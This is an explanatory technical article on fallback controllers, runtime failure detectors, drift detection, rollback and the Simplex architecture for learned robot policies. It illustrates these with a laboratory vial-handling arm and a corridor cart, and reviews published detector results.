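# Rollback, fallback and drift detection in learned robotic systems

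## How a learned robot can be corrected after release

Fallback, drift detection and rollback are ways to limit the harm when a robot with learned behaviour goes wrong after release. A fallback transfers control to a second controller during a task. Drift detection looks for lasting changes in the robot's behaviour over many tasks, and rollback returns the robot to an earlier version of its software. Testing before release does not remove the need for these methods. Agia (2026) argues in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that a deployed robot will eventually meet situations that cause it to make errors, however large and varied its training data.

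In this example, a laboratory robot arm moves capped glass vials from one rack to another. The example is based on the vial-handling robots that *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) uses to discuss reliability. The arm has worked well for months when its operators install a new version of the software that controls how it grasps the vials.

### What a learned policy is

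The arm is controlled by a learned policy, a function trained from demonstrations or by trial and error that maps what the robot senses to what it does. Here, the policy takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs target movements for the arm and gripper. People recorded examples, often by steering the arm remotely, and a training procedure adjusted the parameters of a neural network until its outputs resembled the recorded movements. No engineer wrote a rule for where the fingers should close on a vial.

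Many recent policies are vision-language-action models. Developers start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, then train it further to output robot actions (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*). Such a model usually outputs an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. In Agia's notation, the policy plans *h* actions, the robot executes the first *k*, and the policy plans again from new observations. Chunks help because a large model may run only a few times a second, while the arm needs commands tens of times a second.

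They also leave gaps between plans. If *k* is 8 and the arm takes 20 commands a second, the policy makes a new plan every 0.4 seconds. A vial that slips out of the fingers just after one plan starts can fall almost 80 centimetres before the policy responds.

A run, which papers often call an episode or a rollout, is one attempt at a task from start to finish. A version is one fixed set of policy parameters, together with the software and settings that engineers tested it with. The definition must include the software and settings because new parameters combined with an old convention for scaling actions can produce a movement that nobody intended. A release in *Physical AI*, for example, includes the camera preprocessing, controller settings, firmware and calibration as well as the parameters. Activation is the moment a version gets control of the real robot.

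### Why nobody can check a new version like ordinary software

When programmers change ordinary software, a standard tool lists the altered lines and a colleague reads them. The list doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will catch a fault, but it shows where to look. A learned policy has no equivalent that a person can read. Schürholt and Borth (2020) point out in *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress* that every parameter of a network may change in a single epoch (one pass through the training data). Comparing the old and new grasping versions would therefore produce a very long list of changed numbers (Kadam and Parsa put most recent vision-language-action models at 3 to 7 billion parameters), and an engineer could not trace any one of them to a looser grip on a cap.

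*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) calls the effects of design choices in such systems "analytically opaque", meaning that nobody can derive the value of a change from first principles. Engineers therefore have to measure it by running the new version and counting its successes. The measurement is noisy because starting positions differ from run to run, many policies choose their actions partly at random, and trials on real hardware are slow and expensive, which often limits an evaluation to between 10 and 60 trials.

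Suppose the new grasping version moves 20 vials in 20 attempts. The laboratory can then claim, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 14%, because a policy that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of 20 successes in a row (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Even this bound requires independent trials under a fixed protocol. At 200 transfers a day, a failure rate just under 14% could still mean about 28 failures daily.

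Showing that the new version is better than the old one is even harder, because both success rates are estimates. Snyder and colleagues distinguish false positives, where engineers conclude that the new version is better when it is not, from false negatives, where they miss a real improvement. Engineers can make false positives rarer by demanding stronger evidence, but they must then run more trials or accept more false negatives.

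An improved average can also hide a regression, where the new version performs worse than the one it replaced, perhaps only on part of the work. The new grasping version, for example, may handle wide vials better but narrow ones worse. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026), each candidate policy starts again from the same base policy and trains on all the selected data, so it could lose a skill that an earlier update had added. Regressions can also occur in systems that use readable code. *Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026) describes a robot-use agent that works through programs, and a higher score on selected tests did not establish that programs that had worked before would still work.

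In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) add that an upgrade can affect more than a robot's skill. It may also change the interfaces to other software, need wider permissions, or break the assumptions on which recovery depends. They therefore treat each new version as a candidate that must pass tests called promotion gates before activation, and go through shadow runs, in which it receives live inputs without controlling the robot. These precautions make a bad activation less likely, but they have the same limits as other tests.

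### Seconds and weeks

Two things can now go wrong in the laboratory, and they call for different responses.

On Tuesday afternoon, the robot's fingers close a little too high on a vial. The cap begins to turn and the glass tilts. The run is failing, and any correction must come within seconds to save the sample.

A rise in a robot's failure rate may take days or weeks to detect because it shows only in the record of many runs. For example, an arm might lose its grip about once in 200 transfers before Monday and about once in 50 afterward. At 200 transfers a day, that is about four slips a day instead of one, but nobody watching a single slip could tell that the rate had changed.

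Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, use a slightly different division, separating real-time decisions, whole episodes, and the long cycle in which engineers deploy, evaluate and retrain a robot. For correcting a robot after release, the important boundary is the end of the run, because its outcome can no longer be changed after that point, though it still provides evidence about future runs.

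Distribution shift, a statistical difference between the situations a robot meets and those in its training data, often causes both problems. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that has to fly at night with a vision model trained on daytime pictures. In the laboratory, the shift might come from a new supplier's caps, a loose camera mount, or worn finger pads. A policy can also cause the shift itself when a clumsy grasp leaves the vial in a position that no demonstration contained.

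Drift is a lasting change in the robot's behaviour or results after activation, whatever its cause. It differs from distribution shift, which does no harm if the policy copes with the change, as it may with new caps. Drift can also occur without any shift, for example when Monday's new parameters change the robot's behaviour while the vials, lighting and hardware stay the same. The distinction affects the choice of remedy. If the camera has moved, rolling back to the old version may achieve nothing, because that version will receive the same displaced images.

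### Within a run: a watcher and a fallback controller

If a vial tilts during a run, a watcher can respond. A watcher is a component that observes the run and raises an alarm or intervenes. It might compare the force on the fingers with the force expected at that stage of the grasp, or check that the vial rises when the gripper does. A fixed limit on force would either interrupt good work or miss a real problem, because the force that counts as normal depends on the stage of the task. *Physical AI* gives the example of resistance at the cap, which is normal while the arm tightens it but may indicate a fault before the threads engage.

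The second part is a fallback controller, which is another controller or a fixed manoeuvre that takes over when the learned policy is no longer trusted. An alarm alone is not enough because, as Sinha and colleagues observe, a robot must always choose some action. Standing still is also an action, and a poor one for an arm holding a tilting vial above a hard floor. A sensible fallback would keep hold of the vial, lower it onto the nearest support and wait for a person. In the Simplex architecture, the fallback is a simpler controller that engineers have verified in advance.

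A fallback controller can keep the robot safe only from certain states, called the recoverable set. This set may include a vial tilting between the fingers, but it excludes a vial in free fall, which no arm controller can save. Sinha and colleagues also warn that a fallback can add hazards, such as when a drone that lands after its vision fails comes down on a busy road.

A watcher can miss a failure, which means a run fails without an alarm, or raise a false alarm when nothing is wrong. Agia counts a detector as correct if it raises an alarm at any time during a run that fails, or stays silent throughout a run that succeeds. An alarm after the glass has broken still counts as correct, so he also records the time of detection. Detection delay, the time between a change and the alarm it causes, determines whether the fallback controller takes over while it can still save the vial. A more sensitive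 watcher usually shortens the delay and misses fewer failures, but it also raises more false alarms, and the arm moves fewer vials if it keeps stopping unnecessarily.

### Across runs: drift detection and rollback

To find out that slips have become four times as frequent, the laboratory has to compare recent runs with the reference behaviour, which is the normal behaviour recorded before the change or during acceptance tests. Quick intervention can't reveal that increase. The comparison needs more than a count of successes. If the record also shows which arm, calibration and software version produced each outcome, engineers can see whether the slips began with Monday's activation on every arm or only on one with worn pads.

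The same terms for mistakes apply, though the quantities change. Detection delay is now measured in runs or days. A false alarm is chance variation mistaken for drift, and it may lead the laboratory to withdraw a version that was an improvement. The laboratory loses a few samples every day for as long as a missed regression lasts.

Rollback means withdrawing the active version and restoring an earlier one. For the vial robot, a version is the whole tested combination of parameters, software and settings. After restoring the earlier version, the operators check the calibration and have the arm complete a set of physical trials before it returns to service.

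The two responses can get in each other's way. A good fallback hides a bad policy. A simplified formula from *Physical AI* makes the size of the effect visible. Let *p* be the chance that a step succeeds at the first attempt, *d* the chance that the watcher notices a failed step, and *r* the chance that the robot then recovers and completes it. The chance of completing a procedure of *N* equal steps is

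$$P = [\,p + (1-p)\,d\,r\,]^{N}.$$

Take 50 steps, and suppose that the new version lowers *p* from 0.99 to 0.98. Without a watcher, the share of completed procedures falls from 61% to 36%, which is hard to overlook. With *d* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.8 it falls only from 87% to 76%. The laboratory is much better off, and it has a weaker signal that anything is wrong, although the policy has deteriorated by the same amount in both cases. (The numbers are arithmetic, and they assume that the steps are independent and that a recovery leaves no hidden damage.)

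When a robot has a fallback, its success at a whole task may be due to the fallback rather than the learned policy. The remedy is to record how often the fallback acts and to judge the policy by what it achieves before the fallback takes over. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* addresses the same problem by testing candidates skill by skill.

### What each response can restore

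Watchers and drift detection restore nothing by themselves. They supply the occasion to act.

A fallback controller can return the robot to a safe state and sometimes save the task, but it does not change the policy. If the new version grips narrow vials too high, it will do so again in the next run, and the laboratory will have to rely on the monitor to catch the error every time.

Rollback can restore the earlier policy for future runs, but it cannot undo runs that have already gone wrong. In the words of *Physical AI*, "A spilled sample remains lost after rollback." Rollback also cannot recover a vial into which the robot has dispensed the wrong reagent, or repair worn pads. Some firmware cannot return to its earlier state, so a technician needs a separate recovery procedure.

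Restoring the old parameters may leave traces of the new version elsewhere in the software. Some robots have an orchestrator, a higher-level program that chooses which skill to use and keeps notes from earlier runs. If a new version of the grasping policy failed often, the orchestrator may have noted that the learned grasp should be avoided. After a rollback, that note would steer the robot away from the restored policy, even though it works. The system in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* therefore marks such notes as unverified whenever a new version is adopted or rolled back, and lets later runs test them again.

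The physical scene needs a separate check. If the connection fails after the arm has put down a vial but before the confirmation arrives, the restored software's records will show an unfinished transfer. If the software repeats the command, the arm may close on an empty rack or move a second vial. If the step was dispensing, the sample could receive a double dose. Returning the arm to its earlier position does not help, because the vials stay where they are. The system has to look at the racks again, compare them with the last outcome it verified, and set aside any sample whose state remains uncertain.

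Some steps, such as mixing a reagent into a sample, are irreversible. The robot therefore has to check the vial's identity and the process conditions before such a step, when a misplaced vial can still be moved.

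## Watchers: detecting that a run is failing

A watcher on the vial-handling arm uses a stream of measurements to determine whether to interrupt a run. It reads a signal, such as the camera images, the planned movements or the activity inside the policy's network, and computes a score that should rise when the run is going badly. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

An engineer could write the score by hand, as in the grip-force check described earlier, but each new task would need new rules. The watchers below instead learn what is normal from recorded runs. They differ mainly in the signal they use, which largely determines which failures they can detect.

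### Disagreement between successive plans

Successive action chunks usually overlap. If a chunk holds 16 actions and the robot executes 8 before replanning, the remaining 8 cover the same time steps as the first 8 of the next chunk. Sentinel, a watcher that Agia develops in his thesis, compares these two sets of actions. In a familiar situation, a policy may pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but it shouldn't switch sides with every new chunk.

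Comparing one old plan with one new plan would be misleading. Many policies draw their actions at random, and may draw "left" once and "right" the next time when nothing is wrong. Sentinel therefore samples a batch of plans each time and measures the statistical distance $\hat D$ between the old batch and the new one. The score after *j* such comparisons is the running total

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat{D}\big(\bar{\pi}_{ik},\, \tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}\big),$$

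where *k* is the number of actions executed between plans, $\bar{\pi}_{ik}$ is the distribution of the overlapping actions in the older plan, and $\tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}$ is the distribution of the same actions in the newer one. Because the distances add up, a slight jitter that lasts for the whole run can raise an alarm even if no single pair of plans stands out. Agia calls this part STAC, for statistical measures of temporal action consistency.

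STAC misses failures in which the arm's plans stay consistent, such as when it stalls or smoothly puts a vial in the wrong rack. Sentinel covers these cases with a slower check, in which a general vision-language model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and outputs whether the run is on course. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is too slow for a tilting vial but may be fast enough for a stuck arm. Sentinel raises an alarm if either STAC or the vision-language model detects a failure.

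Agia tested the parts on diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. In one simulated task, two mobile robots close a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs under familiar conditions and in 41% when the boxes had unfamiliar sizes. With a threshold set from 50 successful runs, STAC caught 99% of the failures and wrongly flagged 6% of the successful runs. Its alarms came after about 7 seconds on average under familiar conditions and 15 seconds with the unfamiliar boxes. Another watcher measured how far the policy's internal encoding of the scene was from past examples. It flagged every successful run with an unfamiliar box because it treated anything unfamiliar as a failure.

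In simulated tests where the policy mostly failed by making no progress, STAC detected only 44% of failures. Adding the video check raised this to 93% but also raised the false-alarm rate by 7%. When the model received a single image instead of video, it classified every successful box-closing run as a failure.

The real-robot test was much smaller. A mobile robot pushed a chair into place in 10 runs that succeeded and 10 that failed. STAC caught 8 of the failures and the video check caught 9. Together they caught all 10, after 9.6 seconds on average, and raised one false alarm. This is encouraging, but a watcher that catches only 74% of failures would still catch all 10 about one time in twenty. Similarly, one false alarm in 10 successful runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 39%.

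### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Sentinel's threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past scores to set a limit with a known error rate. The engineers collect *M* successful runs and note each run's final score, which is also its highest because the score is a running total of distances that are never negative. They then set the threshold so that, say, 95% of these final scores lie below it.

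The guarantee assumes that the runs are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. The score of a new successful run is then equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top 5%. This holds whatever the distribution of the scores.

The same argument gives the minimum number of calibration runs needed for a given false-alarm bound. Even if the threshold is set at the highest calibration score, a new good run has a 1/(*M* + 1) chance of exceeding it. The lowest bound possible with the chair test's 10 calibration runs is therefore about 9%, and a 5% bound needs at least 19 runs.

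Like the grip force, many scores have a normal level that depends on the stage of the task, so the threshold has to vary with time. The simplest method is to set the threshold at each moment to the 95th percentile of the calibration scores for that moment, but this breaks the guarantee because a good run has many chances to cross the threshold. If a run had 100 independent moments, over 99% of good runs would cross it at least once (1 − 0.95^100). Scores at neighbouring moments are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but it can still exceed 5%.

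Functional conformal prediction solves this by reducing each run to one number. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, split the successful runs into two groups. The first group gives the mean score $\mu_t$ at each moment *t* and a measure of its usual spread $m_t$. For each run *i* in the second group, with scores $s_{i,t}$, they find the largest excess over the mean, in units of the spread:

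$$R_i = \max_t \frac{s_{i,t}-\mu_t}{m_t}.$$

If *q* is the value that a share 1 − α of these numbers stay below, the threshold is $\delta_t = \mu_t + q\,m_t$. A good run crosses it somewhere only if its own *R* exceeds *q*, so the ranking argument applies to the run as a whole and α limits the chance of any false alarm during it. (Liu and colleagues use the plain empirical quantile without the small correction for finite samples, so they treat α as a target and measure the actual rate.)

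They also compared the two methods using OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model, on LIBERO-10, a simulated set of ten long manipulation tasks. They scored each method by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that the watcher flags and the share of good runs that it leaves alone. A watcher that always raises an alarm, or never does, scores 50%. Separate percentiles scored 62% and raised alarms on average 15% of the way through failed runs, counting missed failures as 100%. The whole-run method scored 74%, with alarms at 45% on the same measure. Much of the apparent speed of separate percentiles came from a threshold that was too easy to cross.

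A time-varying threshold also requires an estimate of how far along the run is. The current run's total length isn't known in advance, so Liu and colleagues estimate its progress from the average length of the successful runs. A run that is slow but otherwise fine will therefore be compared with the threshold for a later stage.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a score made of random noise would satisfy it and catch almost no failures. As Agia notes, a guarantee about catching failures would also require failed runs in the calibration set.

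### Unusual observations and uncertain actions

Failed runs are expensive to collect on a real robot because they can damage it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a watcher that needs no failed runs. It uses two scores and raises an alarm only when both cross their thresholds.

The first score measures how unusual the robot's observations are. Römer and colleagues freeze a small neural network with random parameters and train a second network to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. The second network is trained to match the first only on scenes of that kind, so the gap between their outputs grows when the scene is new. Both networks take the policy's own encoding of the observation as input, which leaves out much of what is irrelevant to the task. FIPER sums the gaps over a short window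 of recent plans, because a policy often handles one odd image but not a series of them.

The second score measures the policy's uncertainty about what to do. FIPER samples a batch of action chunks from the same observation, sorts the actions for each future step into bins, and computes the entropy, which is low when the actions fall into a few bins and high when they scatter across many. Variance would be a worse measure because it can be large even when every chunk is sound. If a vial can be gripped equally well from the left or the right, the sampled chunks form two tight groups far apart, which have a large variance but fairly low entropy.

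Suppose the laboratory's supplier changes the colour of the caps. The observation score rises, but FIPER raises no alarm if the policy still proposes clear, consistent grasps. Requiring both alarms reduces false alarms, because two alarms can't occur together more often than either occurs alone, so a bound on one also holds for the pair. Accepting either alarm increases false alarms. Liu and colleagues point out that if each of two alarms has a false-alarm rate of at most α, the combined rate is only guaranteed to be at most 2α. Sentinel as a whole has no such bound, because its video check has no calibrated threshold.

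Because FIPER requires both signals, it can miss a failure when the policy is confidently wrong, or catch it too late when the policy becomes uncertain only after the damage is done. Römer and colleagues report that FIPER was both the most accurate and the fastest method across five simulated and real environments. When Liu and colleagues compared it with their own watcher on OpenVLA in simulation, FIPER had the best balanced accuracy of any method, 81%, but its average alarm came almost half a run length after the failure had begun. OpenVLA normally chooses its actions without randomness, so they had to create artificial variation for the entropy score, which may have put FIPER at a disadvantage. On π0, a vision-language-action model that does sample its actions, balanced accuracy was 87% and the delay was 18% of the run. In their real-robot tests, balanced accuracy was 80% for picking up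 cubes but 51%, close to chance, for folding cloth.

### Classifiers on the policy's internal features

If failed runs are available, engineers can train a classifier to recognise them. SAFE, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2025, reads the policy's hidden state, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its output. A small network turns this list into a risk score at each step, and functional conformal prediction sets the threshold. SAFE adds little computation because it needs no extra samples from the policy. In a timing test by Liu and colleagues, a policy took 67 milliseconds to plan with or without SAFE, while STAC's repeated sampling raised the time to 224 milliseconds.

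The weak point is the training labels. Usually only the outcome of a run is known, so SAFE labels every moment of a failed run as a failure. If the arm moves normally for 20 seconds and then drops the vial, the classifier trains on 20 seconds of normal movement labelled as failure. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) argue in *FailureSpot* that this blurs the boundary between normal and failing behaviour. People could mark when each failure begins, but they would have to inspect the recordings frame by frame.

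FailureSpot reduces this work in two stages. It first trains the classifier on rough labels computed from the policy's actions, using inconsistent plans and unusually large movements as signs of trouble. It then selects the runs on which the classifier is least certain, and people label those moment by moment. People labeled 15% of the runs on the training tasks this way.

Ma and colleagues tested this in simulation, with 500 LIBERO-10 runs for each of three policies. They trained on three of the ten tasks and held out the other seven as unfamiliar test tasks. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC does not measure how often a particular threshold would raise false alarms.

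| Policy (success rate) | SAFE, unfamiliar tasks | FailureSpot, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0 (81.4%) | 67.7% | 81.8% |
| π0-FAST (61.4%) | 69.5% | 82.6% |
| OpenVLA (53.8%) | 54.5% | 50.3% |

These figures are for the simpler of two classifier designs. On OpenVLA, no method in the comparison reached 60% on unfamiliar tasks, so the better labels didn't help where the features carried little usable information. For the other two policies, FailureSpot also identified more accurately when failures occurred. At its most accurate threshold, its alarms came on average slightly before the moment people had marked as the start of the failure.

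Earlier alarms can come with lower accuracy. When Liu and colleagues trained SAFE on OpenVLA with the usual labels, balanced accuracy was 80%, but the average alarm came 93% of the way through the failed runs. When they replaced those labels with a risk that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed run, the average alarm came 64% of the way through, but balanced accuracy fell to 69%.

Ma and colleagues also observed how the policies failed. π0 commonly repeated the same unsuccessful grasp, with successive plans that agreed closely. π0-FAST, a variant that generates its actions differently, more often swung the arm about. A watcher based on disagreement between successive plans, like Sentinel's STAC, should therefore work better on π0-FAST. A simplified version of STAC did, with an AUROC of 73% on π0-FAST against 64% on π0 for unfamiliar tasks, and 84% against 48% for familiar ones.

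In tests by Liu and colleagues, full STAC caught 94% of π0's failures but, by arithmetic from their figures, also flagged about 78% of successful runs. Both groups tested STAC as a competitor, without Sentinel's video check, so their results don't show how well the whole system works. They are still good evidence that Agia's results for diffusion policies don't automatically carry over to vision-language-action models.

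### Predicting the risk of the next action

If the policy proposes a movement that will knock over an upright vial, a watcher that uses only the current image can't detect the problem until the vial tilts. ReAP, a system by Liu and colleagues, also estimates what the proposed movement will lead to.

It has two parts, a detector and a predictor. The detector turns the current camera images into a compact description and gives it a risk score. Liu and colleagues train the detector on successful and failed runs, using the steadily rising risk labels described above. The predictor takes the current description and the proposed actions and estimates what the description will be after the robot has carried them out, usually 10 control steps later. The detector's scoring layer then scores this predicted description. Either part can raise an alarm on its own.

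A predictor of this kind could score well by ignoring the actions and learning which scenes tend to end in failure. Liu and colleagues tested for this and found that the proposed actions do contribute to the prediction. Balanced accuracy on OpenVLA fell from 76% to 67% when they gave the predictor actions from a different run of the same task, and to 60% when they retrained it with all actions set to zero.

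In simulation, they tested four combinations of policy and task set, with 150 test runs for each LIBERO-10 policy and 96 for each policy on RoboTwin, a set of two-armed tasks. Balanced accuracy lay between 77% and 87%, averaged over false-alarm targets from 5% to 25%. The detailed counts for one setting, with a target of 15% for each part, show how much the policy matters:

- On π0, ReAP caught 51 of 60 failures and flagged 3 of 90 good runs.
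- On OpenVLA, it caught 62 of 75 failures and flagged 21 of 75 good runs.

Each part on its own flagged 17% to 19% of OpenVLA's good runs, slightly above the target. Flagging a run whenever either part did so raised the figure to 28%.

Alarms came an average of 8% of the run's length before the failure began on OpenVLA and 4.5% on π0, or about 43 and 24 frames in a failed run of 535 frames. These averages exclude missed failures. They are also approximate because another AI model estimated when each failure started.

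In the real-robot tests, two arms controlled by π0.5, a successor to π0, performed three tasks, with 40 test runs each. ReAP's balanced accuracy was 90% for stacking plates, 80% for picking up cubes and 71% for folding cloth. SAFE reached 89%, 68% and 69% on the same recordings. With so few runs, the gaps on plates and cloth could easily be due to chance. ReAP's detector takes about 10 milliseconds per image and doesn't have to wait for the policy. The predictor adds about 14 milliseconds to each plan.

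### When new runs no longer resemble the old ones

All the thresholds above depend on exchangeability, which the laboratory breaks when it activates a new grasping version, because the calibration runs came from the old one. If the new version grips more slowly or moves in a different rhythm, good runs can produce scores that no earlier good run produced, and the false-alarm rate can rise above its bound. Failures may also look different under the new version and leave the score low, so the watcher misses them. Watchers that read hidden states are especially vulnerable, because retraining changes what those states represent.

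Liu and colleagues tested ReAP under a large change by training and calibrating it on one policy and using it on another. When moved from OpenVLA to π0, it had a balanced accuracy of 82%, compared with 87% for a watcher trained on π0. When moved from π0 to OpenVLA, it had 68%, compared with 77% for a watcher trained on OpenVLA. ReAP can be moved between policies because its only inputs are images and proposed actions.

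New surroundings cause the same trouble even when the policy is unchanged. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE under such conditions and tried to repair it with contrast sets, which are small, deliberate changes to known situations. They added a distracting object to a scene or reworded the instruction, without changing the goal, and let the policy attempt the task again. They then added the new runs to the classifier's training data, the calibration data, or both, so that the threshold reflected some of the variation the robot will meet after release.

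The simulation tests used π0 and OpenVLA on shifted versions of the original tasks. The tests on a real Franka arm used π0 and π0-FAST with new objects, clutter, different lighting and changed starting positions. The reported results are F1 scores averaged over α from 0.1 to 0.9. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught.

| Setting | Always raise an alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
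|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real robot, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four settings, but the first column shows that on the real robot with π0, a watcher that declared every run a failure would have scored higher than either system. Such a watcher gets a high F1 when most runs fail, as they did here, but the result still shows that the trained classifier performed poorly. The averages over α also include values that no laboratory would use, since a target of 0.9 tolerates false alarms in 90% of good runs. At α = 0.1, F1 on the real robot rose from 0.17 with SAFE to 0.30 with SAFECAST for π0, and from 0.63 to 0.69 for π0-FAST.

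The choice of variations matters more than their number. Changing scenes and instructions together gave better F1 in simulation than changing only one of them, but adding a wider mixture, including new lighting and table textures, generally made detection worse. The method covers only the kinds of changes included in those variations, and Rajaprakash and colleagues say that it does not restore the formal guarantee.

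Recalibration also can't make up for scores that separate good runs from bad ones poorly, because moving the threshold only trades missed failures for false alarms, or the reverse. Liu and colleagues trained several watchers on seven LIBERO-10 tasks and tested them on the other three. Even with thresholds set using runs from those three tasks, the best balanced accuracy was 68%, because the scores separated good and bad runs poorly on the new tasks.

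### How many alarms are real

In most of these experiments, between a fifth and a half of the test runs failed. A robot in service should fail much less often, so a larger share of the same detector's alarms would be false.

Suppose that 2% of runs fail, and that a watcher catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the good runs. Out of 1,000 runs, 20 fail and the watcher catches 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 good runs, so 18 of its 67 alarms (about 27%) are real. If failed and successful runs were equally common, about 95% of the same watcher's alarms would be real. For the vial robot, at 200 transfers a day, the watcher would cause about 13 interruptions daily, and 3 or 4 of them would be justified.

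Applying the same calculation to the measured results gives the following figures. They assume that the rates from the tests would hold in service.

| Watcher and test | Failures caught | Good runs flagged | Real alarms if 2% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, real chair-pushing (Agia) | 100% | 10% | 17% |
| STAC alone, simulated box-closing (Agia) | 99% | 6% | 25% |
| ReAP, simulated, π0 (Liu and colleagues) | 85% | 3% | 34% |
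| ReAP, simulated, OpenVLA (Liu and colleagues) | 83% | 28% | 6% |

In the worked example, catching every failure would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 27% to 29%. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but for half the alarms to be real, the watcher could flag no more than about 1.8% of good runs. A conformal guarantee at that level needs at least 54 successful calibration runs, and the laboratory would have to collect them again after any change that breaks exchangeability. Whether 13 interruptions a day are acceptable depends on how much each one disrupts work, and a two-second pause to look again is far less disruptive than a full stop that waits for a technician.

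These experiments measure how well failures are detected, not whether the fallback controller then has enough time to save the vial. Liu and colleagues recorded ReAP's alarms on the real robot without letting them alter its movements. Ma and colleagues leave intervention to future work, as do Rajaprakash and colleagues. The practical reason is that researchers have to let a run finish to learn whether an alarm was right. Once a fallback acts on an alarm, they can no longer see how the run would have ended, and a vial that the fallback lowered safely to the bench may never have been in danger. The laboratory can measure its false-alarm rate most directly by recording alarms for a while before it lets them stop the arm.

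## Switching to a verified fallback controller

The monitors described so far check for signs that a run is failing. Engineers who use the Simplex architecture start with the fallback controller instead. They work out which states it can recover from, and let the learned policy act freely while the robot stays in those states.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha described this arrangement in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A doctoral thesis from Sha's group by Crenshaw (2008) presents it as a general technique for combining two algorithms, one for safety and one for features.

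*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting problem. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a much faster one. They let the fast program run first, through an interface that allows it to rearrange the items but not to add, delete or change any. A short check then tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, no matter how the fast program works.

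A robot's commands are harder to check than a sorted list, because there is often no test of whether a movement is correct. Sha's system therefore checks where a command would lead, and rejects it if it might take the robot outside the states from which the simple controller can recover. It executes any other command, even one that may be a mistake.

The learned policy corresponds to the fast program and the fallback controller to the slow one, though the fallback may do little more than stop the robot. A watcher, which papers on Simplex usually call a safety monitor or a decision module, applies the switching rule. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller is based on control laws from the Boeing 747, which airlines had flown for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions where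 the older laws can stabilise it.

Engineers first proposed Simplex for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while it ran, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025). The laboratory that activates a new grasping version on a Monday is in a similar situation. More recently, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the runtime safety layer for robots and vehicles that use large pretrained models.

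### Switching early enough to stop

Suppose the laboratory also has a wheeled cart that carries racks of vials along a corridor. A learned policy drives it, and the fallback controller brakes in a straight line. From speed *v*, with braking *a*, the cart stops after $v^2/(2a)$ metres. The recoverable set therefore contains every combination of speed and distance *d* to the nearest obstacle for which

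$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 1.5 m/s and a braking rate of 2 m/s², the cart needs 0.56 metres. The watcher can't wait until that distance, though, because detecting the problem and switching controllers takes 0.3 seconds, and the cart covers another 0.45 metres in that time. With a delay *τ*, it has to switch while

$$d \ge v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 0.45 + 0.56 = 1.01 \text{ m}.$$

If a slippery floor halves the cart's deceleration, the cart needs 1.58 metres to stop, made up of 0.45 metres travelled before braking starts and 1.13 metres of braking. A watcher that still switches at 1.01 metres leaves only 0.56 metres for braking, so the cart hits the obstacle at about 1.06 m/s. This happens even though the watcher and the brakes work as designed, because the engineers overestimated how well the cart could brake on that floor.

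The calculation also assumes that the speed stays constant during the delay, but the policy is still in control then, and a faulty one might accelerate the cart. If the cart accelerates at 1 m/s² for those 0.3 seconds, it reaches 1.8 m/s and needs about 1.3 metres in total to stop, even on a dry floor. Engineers have to allow for the worst command that the policy could send before the switch, or limit the cart's speed in a way that the policy can't override.

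Designers can allow for the slippery floor by basing the switching distance on the weakest braking they expect. The cart will then switch at 1.58 metres everywhere, including on dry floors where it could safely go closer. Alternatively, they can slow the cart to 1.15 m/s, so that it stops within 1.01 metres even with half the normal braking.

### Approximating the recoverable set

The cart's recoverable set follows from one formula because only speed and distance matter. For most robots, nobody can write down the exact set, so engineers look for a smaller set they can prove is recoverable. The fallback interrupts the robot unnecessarily if this set leaves out too many recoverable states, and the guarantee fails if it includes a state from which the fallback can't recover.

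One method uses a Lyapunov function, a number *V*(*x*) that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. It behaves like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction. If *V* always decreases while the fallback is in control, the robot can't leave a Lyapunov level set, which is the set of all states with *V*(*x*) ≤ *c* for some constant *c*. Engineers choose the largest *c* for which *V* decreases throughout the set and every state in the set is safe.

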